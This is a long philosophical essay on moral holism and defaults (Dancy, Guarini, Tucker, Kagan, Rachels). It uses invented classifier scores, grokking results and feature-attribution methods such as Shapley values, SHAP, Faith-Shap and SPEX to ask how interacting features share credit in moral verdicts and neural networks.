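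Allowing disablers brings weak standards close to Dancy's position, and by Dancy's definition they are already holist. Guarini uses "holism" only for views that go further. He also lets a contributor such as self-defence amplify or attenuate killing's contribution but, to a first approximation, not enable or disable it, because he wants to be able to test killing without the other contributors. In the opening table, this restriction allows the score of 0.5 and excludes the score of 2, where self-defence counts in favour of the act and also stops the killing from counting against it.

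### Default directions

Dancy's own view, which Guarini calls moderate holism, is that a feature can have a default direction that the rest of the case can cancel or reverse. This view keeps some of the appeal of principles, because we can know that pain is bad, and use that knowledge in a new case, without listing every exception.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the idea of a default direction depends on an asymmetry in what needs explaining. When pain is not bad, something must explain why not, but when pain is bad, nothing further has to make it so. The default direction is therefore not simply the more common one.

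The earlier classifier that excuses killing in self-defence, unless the threat was minor, shows how this might work. Adding killing changes the score by −3 in an empty case, by −3 if there is a minor threat, by +1 if there is self-defence, and by −3 if there are both. The shortest explanation starts from −3, with self-defence changing it to +1 unless the threat is minor. If we started from +1 instead, we would have to explain three exceptions. No weak standard holds for killing in this classifier, although one sentence can describe everything the classifier does.

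Suppose that nearly all the cases we feed this classifier are killings in self-defence against serious threats. Killing would raise the score in most of them, but the shortest explanation would still start from −3. Marginal effects can therefore show that a feature's direction changes, but to identify its default direction we also have to judge which explanation is better.

Guarini doubts that the need for explanation is a good test for picking out the right features. Suppose someone tells you that Jill killed Jack and that this was permissible. You ask why, and learn that she did it to save her own life and the lives of others. Guarini says the killing still counts against her act, and reports that his colleagues often press him to explain why. So a feature that contributes in its default direction can also need explaining, which the test rules out.

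Dancy could reply that the colleagues only want a reason to believe that the killing still counts, which a person can need even if nothing further makes it count. Similarly, people may need convincing that a stationary object will stay put, but it doesn't follow that some extra force keeps it there. I think this is a good reply, but it makes the test harder to use, because we must first know which of our puzzles are about morality and which are only about our own doubts.

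Guarini compares three cases to convince his colleagues. In each, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave and many people are trapped behind him.

1. The only way to save everyone is to kill him, and they do.
2. They can save everyone by wounding him gravely but not mortally, and they do.
3. They need only ask him to exert himself a little. He does, and nobody is hurt.

Case 1 is morally more like Case 2 than Case 3. Comparing it with Case 2 might help persuade someone that the killing in Case 1 was permissible, but it would be almost perverse to argue from Case 3 that we may kill a man because we may ask him to make an effort. According to Guarini, this is because the killing and the wounding both count against what was done, though saving many lives outweighs them, while nothing counts against what was done in Case 3.

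Suppose, for illustration, that saving everyone counts +5, killing −4 and wounding −3. The three cases then score 1, 2 and 5, so Case 1 is closest to Case 2. If saving everyone cancelled the wrong of killing but not of wounding, the scores would be 5, 2 and 5, and Case 1 would match Case 3. If it cancelled both wrongs, all three cases would score 5.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks that similarity depends only on contributions that haven't been cancelled. But a holist can instead say that Cases 1 and 2 are alike because each contains a serious reason that saving lives has cancelled, whereas Case 3 never contained one. I still find Guarini's description of Case 1 more convincing, because the survivors would surely owe something to the dead man's family, and that is easier to understand if the killing still counted against what they did. This conclusion is only about one case,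 though, and Guarini accepts that a moderate holist can say the same about it, since a feature keeps its default direction unless something reverses it.

### Keeping the scale

Tucker argues that we can still think of weighing reasons on a scale if their contributions change with context. Physical weight also depends on context, since objects weigh less in space, and you weigh slightly less when the Moon is overhead. But once we hold the relevant features of the context fixed, the weight does not change. He therefore first uses the context to determine each reason's embedded weight, and then adds up the weights.

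Tucker's example is two people, Bert and Ernie. Benefiting either one alone gives you a reason that weighs 10 units, but benefiting both gives you reasons that weigh 18 units in total, not 20. On Tucker's account the weights still add, because each benefit attenuates the other, so that each weighs 9 when they occur together.

We can treat killing in self-defence the same way. Self-defence could keep its weight of +2 and attenuate killing from −3 to −1.5, or killing could keep its weight and amplify self-defence to +3.5. The sum is 0.5 in both cases. Drai's objection that such weights are unprincipled applies here too. Tucker answers that we can't choose weights one case at a time, because something that modifies a reason in one case should do so in a wide range of cases.

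We can test this. Suppose wounding scores −2 alone. If self-defence halves the weight of any harm, wounding in self-defence should score −1 + 2 = 1. If instead any harm adds 1.5 to the weight of self-defence, it should score −2 + 3.5 = 1.5. The classifier's actual score could rule out one or both of these accounts, so Drai's objection is too strong. It still has some force, because a rule on which self-defence takes 1.5 off the weight of any harm would also predict 1.5, and we couldn't determine from further scores of this kind whether the harm got lighter or the self-defence got heavier.

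Tucker thinks the best case for holism comes from partiality. If you can save either your wife or two strangers, it seems permissible to save your wife. An atomist might say that the marriage is a second reason, added to the value of her life. Tucker says that it amplifies the reason you already have. He finds it comical to imagine a husband thinking that he should let his wife die if she were all he had to lose, but that he can save her because he would lose his marriage too. I think he is right about the husband, but his argument depends on what the husband cares about when he acts, and a classifier's scores give us nothing comparable. If a life counts for 10, adding 10 for the marriage gives the same score as doubling the weight of the life.

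We can also give up addition and keep atomism. Luke Robinson explores this option in *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model*, which takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Kagan pointed out that the simple picture of weighing assumes both that contributions add up and that no factor alters the weight or direction of another. We could drop either assumption. If we drop only the first, killing still contributes −3 and self-defence +2 in every case, but we combine them in some way other than addition. For instance, if we add the two contributions and then subtract a quarter of their product, we get −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, the classifier's score.

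It is hard to say what "contributes −3" means here, since adding killing to self-defence lowers the score by only 1.5. Robinson argues that an atomistic option needs an account of contribution that makes sense of such claims, and he considers whether Ross's theory could supply one. Ross's talk of what an act "tends" to be suggests that the −3 could be what killing would do to the score if nothing else were relevant. But the number would then describe a different case from the one we wanted to explain.

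Tucker's scale and the atomistic alternative can be made to fit the same scores. To choose between them for a particular network, we would have to find out whether the network's internal quantity for killing changes when self-defence is present, or stays the same until a later step combines it with self-defence.

### Can a system learn without defaults?

Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* contrasts his moderate holism with an extreme version, on which a feature is a reason only in a context. Guarini thinks this could mean two things, and he uses "extreme holism" for the weaker one. On this reading, killing and freedom from a burden each contribute in a definite direction within a particular case, but neither has a default direction across cases.

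The best examples for extreme holism are features like driving on the left, which counts against your driving in France and in favour of it in Britain. It makes no sense to ask which of these is the default. A classifier shows the same pattern when a feature raises the score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so that the explanation is equally short whichever direction is treated as the default.

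The stronger reading is what Guarini calls ultra holism. When killing and freedom occur together, "killing to escape a burden" contributes as a whole, and neither feature has a share of its own. He presents this as a possible view and doesn't attribute it to Dancy. Blackmail is probably the best example of it. You may ask someone for money, and you may usually tell other people an embarrassing truth about him, but you may not demand money for keeping quiet. It is hard to say how much each part of the act contributes to the wrong.

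Marginal effects can't test ultra holism. We can calculate the effect of adding killing to freedom whatever the network does inside, but an ultra holist will deny that this effect is killing's share. The adding network and the table of stored answers in the previous section gave identical scores, so their marginal effects are identical too.

Guarini argues against both views in a different way. He says neither can explain how anyone classifies a case they haven't met before. Against ultra holism, he argues that if the parts of cases don't matter, every case is equally similar to every other. He pictures three cases at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A new case would be equally far from all three, so the old cases wouldn't help anyone classify it.

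Extreme holism allows similarities, because features contribute in different directions within each case. But suppose you have learned one case with features A and B and another with B, C and D, and then meet a case with A and D. To use what you know, you would have to take A's direction from the first case and D's from the second. Guarini says that this treats those directions as defaults, which extreme holism forbids. Without defaults, we would be "massive lookup tables", with a separate entry for every case and no way to judge new ones.

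Experiments on arithmetic in small neural networks show that the argument against extreme holism fails. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of operations such as addition on a clock face. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. The researchers left part of each table out of training and found that on many operations the networks eventually filled in the missing entries perfectly, sometimes long after memorising the rest. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

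*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the rest.

Neither group was writing about moral reasons, but their results bear on Guarini's argument. If the first number is 100, the answer takes every value from 0 to 112 exactly once as the second number runs from 0 to 112. So 100 on its own favours no answer over any other, and the same is true of every number in either position. The network still gets new pairs right even though no number has a default direction.

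It does so by giving each number a fixed code. Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a dial, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To combine two angles x and y, it uses the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. Each term on the right multiplies something about the first number by something about the second, so the two numbers interact. The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches the combined one. It does all this at five different frequencies, which reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

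Guarini could answer that the angle for 100 is effectively a default, because it is something general that the network applies to new cases. The angle is certainly general, but Dancy's defaults count for or against something, and the angle for 100 does neither until there is a second number. If any constant role counts as a default, extreme holism is false of every system that generalises, but only because we have changed what extreme holism denies.

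The same pattern appears with more than two numbers and with multiplication. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports perfect generalisation on sums of up to five numbers, where knowing four of the five still leaves every answer equally likely. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on 30 per cent of the pairs can learn multiplication with remainders by turning it into addition, as people once did with logarithm tables. Here too, no single number except zero makes any product more likely than another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different circuits for the same sums.

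A network does need some regularity in how the features combine. Power and colleagues tried a rule that divides the first number by the second if the second is odd and subtracts the second from the first if it is even, so the second number determines how the first one counts. Their networks generalised on this too. But on x³ + xy² + y, with remainders after division by 97, the networks only memorised the entries they were trained on and never generalised within the training time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from. Moral cases might resemble either rule, and these arithmetic results don't show which. A default direction is one regularity that would make moral cases learnable, and it may well be the one people rely on, but Guarini's argument works only if no other regularity would make them learnable.

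The adding network doesn't undermine Guarini's argument against ultra holism, because it gives 100 the same code in every pair instead of treating "100 and 50" as a unit with its own stored answer. If an ultra holist accepted this kind of shared code, Guarini would say that she had moved to a weaker holism. The early stage of training slightly supports his argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a shift from a memorising solution to a generalising one. While the network relied on memory, it behaved as Guarini expects a lookup table to behave, getting nearly every training pair right but doing badly on pairs it hadn't seen.

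## How can credit be shared among features that interact?

In the previous section's first example, an empty case scored 0, killing −3, self-defence +2 and killing in self-defence +0.5. The last score is 1.5 more than the sum of the two separate scores. To explain it with one number for each feature, we have to divide those 1.5 points between the features somehow. The best-known method gives half to each.

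### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way for the players in a game to divide what they had earned together. For a classifier, the features are the players and the score is what they earn. Start with an empty case, add the features one at a time, and credit each with its marginal effect at the moment it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Two features can come in only two orders:

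| Order | Credit to killing | Credit to self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| killing first | −3 | +3.5 |
| self-defence first | −1.5 | +2 |
| average | −2.25 | +2.75 |

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

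The first two rows of the table match the two descriptions that Tucker's scale allowed, in which either killing amplifies self-defence or self-defence attenuates killing. The Shapley value is halfway between these rows, so its shares are wrong if either description is true of the network.

The case for splitting the difference rests on four axioms, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, set out as follows:

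- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the case minus the score of the empty case.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add the scores of two classifiers, each feature's shares add up too.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. We can see why by writing our classifier as the sum of three simpler ones. The first gives −3 whenever there is a killing, the second gives +2 whenever there is self-defence, and the third gives +1.5 when there are both. Linearity lets us divide each score separately. The dummy and efficiency axioms assign the whole −3 to killing and the whole +2 to self-defence. The two features are interchangeable in the third classifier, so symmetry and efficiency assign 0.75 to each. The same reasoning applies to any Möbius expansion, so the Shapley value divides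 each term equally among the features in that term.

Of the axioms, symmetry is the one a moral philosopher is most likely to object to. Killing and self-defence are interchangeable in the third classifier's arithmetic, but we normally think that self-defence excuses killing, not the reverse. Someone who thinks self-defence makes killing count for less would credit all 1.5 points to killing, and an ultra holist wouldn't credit them to either feature. The axioms are reasonable rules for dividing money among players, but they don't describe what happened inside a network.

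### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, bring several existing explanation methods under one scheme called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Each method explains a single prediction with a simpler model that adds a starting value and one number for each feature present. They require three properties. The starting value and the numbers must add up to the classifier's actual score, absent features must get zero, and if we change the classifier so that a feature's marginal effect rises or stays the same in every context, that feature's number must not fall. They show that only Shapley values have all three properties.

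Most classifiers can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the score over the values that the missing inputs might have had, given the known inputs. Other ways of removing features give different shares of credit. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) therefore points out that there are many Shapley values, despite the proof of uniqueness. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes a simple model in which SHAP gives substantial credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. The averaging makes this possible. If most killings in the data involve a weapon, learning that there was a weapon lowers the score we should expect, even from a classifier that ignores weapons.

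Lundberg and Lee also show that we can compute Shapley values by regression. We run the classifier with various features removed and fit a weighted sum to the scores, requiring it to be exact when all the features are removed and when none are. For killing in self-defence, the best sum gives killing a weight of −2.25 and self-defence a weight of +2.75. These are also its predictions for each feature alone, where the true scores are −3 and +2. Regression always returns a best-fitting sum, even when the scores are not additive, just as we can always fit a straight line to points that lie on a curve.

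### An explanation that can't fail to exist

An exclusive-or classifier scores a case +1 if it has exactly one of two features and −1 if it has both or neither. In a case with both features, whichever we add first raises the score by 2 and whichever we add second lowers it by 2. Averaged over the two orders, each feature's share is therefore 0, although changing either feature always flips the verdict.

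With three features, the shares can mislead in a different way. Suppose the classifier gives +1 if the number of features present is odd and −1 if it is even. Adding the features one at a time raises the score by 2, lowers it by 2, then raises it by 2. Each feature's share is two thirds of a point in favour of the act, which makes it look like a modest reason for the act even though it lowers the score in half of the possible combinations of the other two.

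Shares can also be the same for networks that work very differently. All three of these networks give an empty case 0:

| Killing alone | Self-defence alone | Both | Interaction | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 and +2.75 |
| −2.25 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.25 and +2.75 |
| −6 | −1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | −2.25 and +2.75 |

The second network is additive. In the third, killing raises the score of an act of self-defence from −1 to 0.5, so there is not even a weak standard against killing. Someone who saw only the shares couldn't tell which network they came from.

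Every function from sets of features to scores has Shapley values, and they always add up exactly. So an additive explanation of a verdict is no evidence that the network reached it by adding. The earlier table of stored answers never combines anything, yet its features still get separate shares of −3 and +1. Lundberg and Lee don't claim that the model itself adds, since they call the explanation an approximation of the model. But it is easy to read "killing −2.25, self-defence +2.75" as two reasons that the network weighed against each other.

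How well the best sum fits is much better evidence. If the sum predicts the scores of all the other cases, the network's scores are additive, at least in those cases, and if it fails badly, they are not. Readers can check this only if the explanation reports its errors.

### Giving pairs their own entries

We can also list the interactions separately. With two features this is easy: killing gets −3, self-defence gets +2 and the pair gets +1.5. With three features it is harder if we want to stop at pairs, because any interaction among all three then has to be assigned to the pairs or the single features.

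The earlier classifier that excuses killing in self-defence, unless the threat was minor, shows the problem. Its expansion has terms of −3 for killing, +4 for killing with self-defence, and −4 for all three features. Three methods divide the score of a case with all three features as follows:

| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing | −2.33 | −3 | −2.33 |
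| self-defence | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| minor threat | −1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| killing and self-defence | 2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| killing and minor threat | −2 | −1.33 | −2 |
| self-defence and minor threat | −2 | −1.33 | −2 |
| total | −5 | −3 | −3 |

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over contexts. It treats the pair as one feature, puts the features in a random order, and measures the interaction given the features that come before the pair. Killing and self-defence have an interaction of 4 without the minor threat and 0 with it, so the average is 2. The table's entries for single features in that column are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole score. Adding the entries for pairs therefore counts some of the score twice and gives a total of −5 instead of −3.

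Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that its scores add up to the right total. The index assigns each single feature its effect when added to an empty case. It assigns everything else to the three pairs, including the −4 that belongs to all three features, which it divides equally among them.

*Faith-Shap* extends the regression behind SHAP. It finds the values for single features and pairs that best fit the scores of all the cases, again fitting the empty and complete cases exactly. In this example, the fit is off by 0.67 in each of the other six cases. The Shapley-Taylor entries are exact for single features but off by 1.33 for every pair. They give killing in self-defence a score of −0.33, which would make it impermissible, whereas Faith-Shap gives 0.33 and the right verdict.

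The entries for the minor threat are negative, zero and positive. In the classifier itself, a minor threat lowers the score by 4 when there is a killing in self-defence and otherwise has no effect. Faith-Shap gives it +0.67 because that value makes the overall fit as good as possible, and the negative entries for the pairs offset it. It would be a mistake to read the +0.67 as a contributory standard in favour of acts that respond to minor threats.

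The methods can differ even on whether there are pairwise interactions. Suppose a classifier gives 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to each single feature and 1/3 to each pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find reasonable, since no feature can produce a 1 alone. Faith-Shap instead gives 1/3 to each single feature and 0 to each pair, because the interaction of any two features is +1 without the third and −1 with it, which averages to zero. Both sets of scores add up to 1, but neither describes the rule well.

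*Faith-Shap* gives an example that favours its own method. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each worker adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Since a lone worker produces nothing, the Shapley-Taylor index gives individuals 0 and must then give every pair +0.1 to reach the right total, as if the pairs worked well together. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each worker and −0.091 to each pair. This is a fair criticism of the Shapley-Taylor index, but the problem arises only because we want a shorter list that leaves out larger groups. If the list included groups of every size, both methods would give the Möbius expansion, and we wouldn't need to choose between them.

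### Costs and findings on short texts

Like the full expansion, these numbers usually take too much computation to calculate exactly, so researchers estimate them from a sample. *Faith-Shap* tested the language model BERT on 15-word film reviews, for which an exact answer takes 32,768 runs. To reach the same accuracy as each other, the Faith-Shap index needed about 887 runs, the Shapley-Taylor index 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. The last two used a different sampling method, which accounts for much of the gap.

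The interactions it found are easy to recognise. In "I have never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each counted against a favourable verdict on its own, but their interaction was strongly positive, at 0.818. In a review that called something "the only good element" of a film, "only" and "good" were each positive, but their interaction was −0.375. In a different sentiment model, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that "both" strengthened the effect of "inspiring".

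### Searching among hundreds of words

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and more than 166 million groups of three, far too many to test one by one. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) rely on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter, and search for these with a Fourier transform. Like the Möbius expansion, the transform gives every set of features a term. The Fourier term for a set T is the average of the score over all cases, with the score's sign flipped when an odd number of the features in T are present. For a pair, this is a quarter of the interaction averaged over every context.

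SPEX masks many words at a time, in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes. These codes let a receiver find the few bits of a message that went wrong, and SPEX uses them to find the few sets of words that have large terms. It uses Fourier terms because small random variations in the scores stay small. The SPEX paper reports that an earlier search using the Möbius expansion failed in practice because it magnified them.

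Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages. For long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs up to about 20 per cent better than methods that give each word a single number. In one passage of 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked most important contained the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

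They also tested a version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model has to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people.

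That diagnosis is plausible, and assigning credit to each word separately would have hidden it. But it comes from one prompt and one model, and the four units are words, not moral features such as killing or rescue. An interaction also does not show that the model stored the puzzle as a single item.

For a text of 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten. It runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and calculates the Fourier terms from the trees, which requires no further runs. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

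Butler and colleagues compared their method, ProxySPEX, with the lasso, a regression that fits one weight per word and shrinks small weights towards zero. ProxySPEX reproduced the language models' outputs roughly 15 to 25 per cent better, and it kept improving with data from more runs after the lasso had stopped. This is evidence that the models were not adding up separate contributions from words. If they had been, the extra data should have improved the lasso too.

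They also applied the method to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. The researchers switched off groups of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 while it answered history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the effect in later layers than in early ones. Taking interactions into account also let them remove more heads for the same loss of accuracy.

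ProxySPEX works because the important interactions tend to be hierarchical. When a set of words had one of the largest Fourier terms, usually more than 80 per cent of the sets made by leaving out one word did too. A purely joint effect produces this pattern automatically, so the pattern doesn't show that words which count together also count separately. Suppose a classifier gives −4 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Its Fourier terms are −1 for the pair, +1 for each feature and −1 for the empty set. These are all the same size, so the pattern is perfectly hierarchical, even though neither feature has any effect without the other.

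The exclusive-or classifier breaks the hierarchy, since its only nonzero term is for the pair. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees do worse when interactions are not hierarchical, so their method is weakest on this kind of rule. Their conversion formulas also explain why the classifier's Shapley values were zero. The Shapley value of a feature is −2 times the sum of F(S)/|S|, where F(S) is the Fourier term for S and the sum is over odd-sized sets that contain the feature. If a classifier's features interact only in pairs and it has no odd-sized terms, every feature's Shapley value is therefore zero.

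### What shares can't tell us about a change

People often use SHAP to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that these predictions can be no better than guessing. Their result covers every method that is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the score minus the average score of the comparison cases, and linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature gets what it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

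A feature's share of the credit may not show how changing that feature would affect the score, even when a classifier has only one input. Suppose the only input to two classifiers is the seriousness of a threat. Classifier A's score rises from 0 when there is no threat to 4 at seriousness 5, then falls by one point for each further step. Classifier B's score starts at 0 and rises by half a point at every step. At seriousness 6, both give a score of 3. Compared with no threat, the threat gets a share of +3 in both classifiers, because it is the only input. But a slightly more serious threat would lower A's score and raise B's.

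Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any share a feature might receive, and any way the score might respond to small changes in that feature, a moderately flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model with both. A positive share therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the score, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the feature makes no difference. In the worst case, any test that uses only the share to distinguish two kinds of response does no better than a coin toss.

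The theorem assumes inputs that can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover features that are only present or absent. But the three networks with shares of −2.25 and +2.75 show that the same point holds for such features. Removing killing from the case raises the score in two of the networks and lowers it in the third.

A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-variable formulas, the share had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well different methods predicted whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both questions. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case could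 do better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that shares of credit for single features fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves that shares for groups can represent those functions. This supports giving credit to combinations of features, but not the claim that a network treats them as units.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. With only five features, as in Jill's case, we can run the model on every case and check whether killing always counts against an act, without dividing credit among the features.

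## What does removing a feature, or putting a dummy in its place, show?

Investigators rarely run a classifier on every combination of features. It is quicker to remove one feature from a single case and see how far the score moves. Engineers call this ablation. Moral philosophers have long done the same with imaginary cases, and since at least the 1980s they have argued about how much it proves.

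### Smith, Jones and the bath

James Rachels published the best-known example in 1975. In a later version, *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, he compares his method to school experiments that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. Children set fire to paper of several colours to find out whether the colour affects whether it burns. They put one candle under a bell jar and leave another outside to find out whether a candle needs air.

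Rachels uses a pair of cases to compare killing with letting die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones, who also stands to inherit, goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches the boy drown. He is ready to push the boy's head back under, but doesn't need to.

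Rachels argues that neither man behaved better, because they had the same motive and brought about the same result. Nobody would accept Jones's excuse that he only let the boy die. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself, so if a doctor may let a terminally ill patient die for humane reasons, giving a lethal injection for the same reasons is no worse. *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) defends the same form of argument.

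Rachels also explains why most people disagree. The killings we read about in newspapers are mostly murders, often for gain, while the people who let someone die are mostly doctors with hopeless patients. We then blame the killing for what is wrong with the motive. Comparing a classifier's average score for killings with its average for other cases could lead to the same mistake, if most of the killings also involved greed or revenge. Ablation avoids this mistake because it keeps the motive the same.

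Holding the rest fixed is hard, though. Some critics object that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could only kill, because his cousin was in no danger until Smith attacked him. So the stories also differ in the choices each man had. With a classifier that takes a fixed list of features, we can change exactly one input, but when the input is a story, it is again hard to change one feature without changing others.

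### Kagan's objection

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to generalising from one pair of cases to all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) summarises his argument. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this presupposes that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors.

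Some invented scores show how Rachels could be right about Smith and Jones but wrong about doctors:

| Motive | Letting die | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| humane | 0 | −3 |
| greed | −6 | −6 |

Killing makes no difference to the score when the motive is greed, but it lowers the score by 3 when the motive is humane. The interaction of killing and greed is −6 + 3 + 6 + 0 = 3, so we can't infer from Rachels's pair how killing affects the score in the doctors' case.

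Kagan supports his objection by pointing out that there are other matched pairs in which the killing does seem worse. For example (this one isn't Kagan's), two people are hurrying across a narrow bridge to catch a train. One pushes a stranger into the river to get past him. The other sees a stranger fall in and hurries on. Both strangers drown, and many people would think the push was worse. If one matched pair could settle the question for every case, Rachels's pair would prove that killing is never worse in itself, and the bridge pair would prove that it is. A defender of Rachels could say that the bridge pair isn't properly matched, but would then have to identify what else differs between the two cases.

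Kagan also asks why we should add the factors rather than, say, multiply them. This is less of a threat to Rachels's argument, because if killing doubled an act's badness, Smith's act would be twice as bad as Jones's, so judging them equally bad would count against doubling too.

Rachels's inference requires only separability, which is weaker than additivity. Keeling calls one factor separable from another if the ranking of its values stays the same whatever the other factor is. If killing and letting die tie when the motive is greed, separability implies that they also tie when the motive is humane. Brown notes that separability makes sense even if we can only rank cases, whereas additivity requires amounts. So Rachels's inference could be valid for a system that doesn't add. But the bridge pair is evidence against separability too, so Kagan's main objection still holds.

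Brown suggests that contrast arguments mistakenly assume "naive" additivity, which counts overlapping parts twice. His corrected additivity allows happiness to make things better when a person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Additivity can therefore be kept, but the contrast argument still fails. On Brown's definition, comparing a happy virtuous person with an unhappy virtuous person reveals only the difference in value between "not virtuous, or happy" and "not virtuous, or unhappy", and nothing about vicious people follows from that difference.

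Kagan's objection applies mainly to results like Rachels's, where the factor makes no difference. If the two cases in a properly matched pair get different verdicts, the factor matters in at least one context.

### Removing one feature from one case

When we remove a feature from a classifier's input, we make a contrast argument using the network's outputs as the judgements. The invented network gave 0 to an empty case, −3 to killing, +2 to freedom from a forced burden and −4 to both. Freedom therefore counts against Jill's act, which involves killing, but in favour of an act that doesn't. An investigator who removed freedom from only one of these cases would state a false general rule.

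The effects of single ablations need not add up to the score, even within one case. In Jill's case, killing has an effect of −6 (the difference between −4 and 2) and freedom has an effect of −1. These add up to −7, although her score is only 4 below that of an empty case. The extra −3 is the interaction. With two features, the ablation effects always sum to the total change plus the interaction, so we need the score of the empty case to interpret them.

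Removing a feature can also have no effect because another feature is sufficient by itself. In one of Keeling's examples, kindness and a promise to your grandmother are each reason enough to give money to someone in need. Suppose a classifier gives 1 if at least one of these reasons is present and −1 if neither is. When both are present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so each seems irrelevant. Removing both lowers the score to −1.

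A feature's contribution is even harder to detect from verdicts than from scores. In an example from Kagan's *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), you can save a drowning person only by taking a boat that isn't yours. If the rescue easily outweighs the theft, removing the theft leaves the verdict unchanged. Both men in Rachels's example clearly did wrong, so he avoided this problem by asking whether either behaved better.

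### The isolation test

Instead of removing one feature from a case, we could remove everything else. In this isolation test, we ask how a feature would count if it were the only relevant thing about an act. If the features' contributions add up, this gives the same answer as ablation, and it seems to avoid interference from other features.

Dancy objects that the question may not make sense. Guarini illustrates this with a promise that counts only if you can keep it. That ability is an enabler, but it is also relevant, so a test that screens off everything else relevant screens it off too, and we then can't say whether the promise counts.

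Suppose a classifier gives −4 to breaking a promise that you could have kept, 0 to breaking one that you couldn't, and +6 to saving a life. If we isolate the broken promise by setting every other input to 0, the classifier gives 0. This doesn't show that promises never matter, because setting "able to keep it" to 0 describes someone who couldn't keep the promise, rather than leaving the question open.

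Guarini agrees that the traditional test fails. His modified test removes the other contributors, which are the features that themselves count for or against the act, but leaves the tested feature's enabling and disabling conditions as they are. To test killing, for example, we remove lying and promise-breaking but keep whatever killing needs in order to count. In the promise example, we keep the ability and remove the life saved. The classifier then gives −4, so breaking the promise counts against the act.

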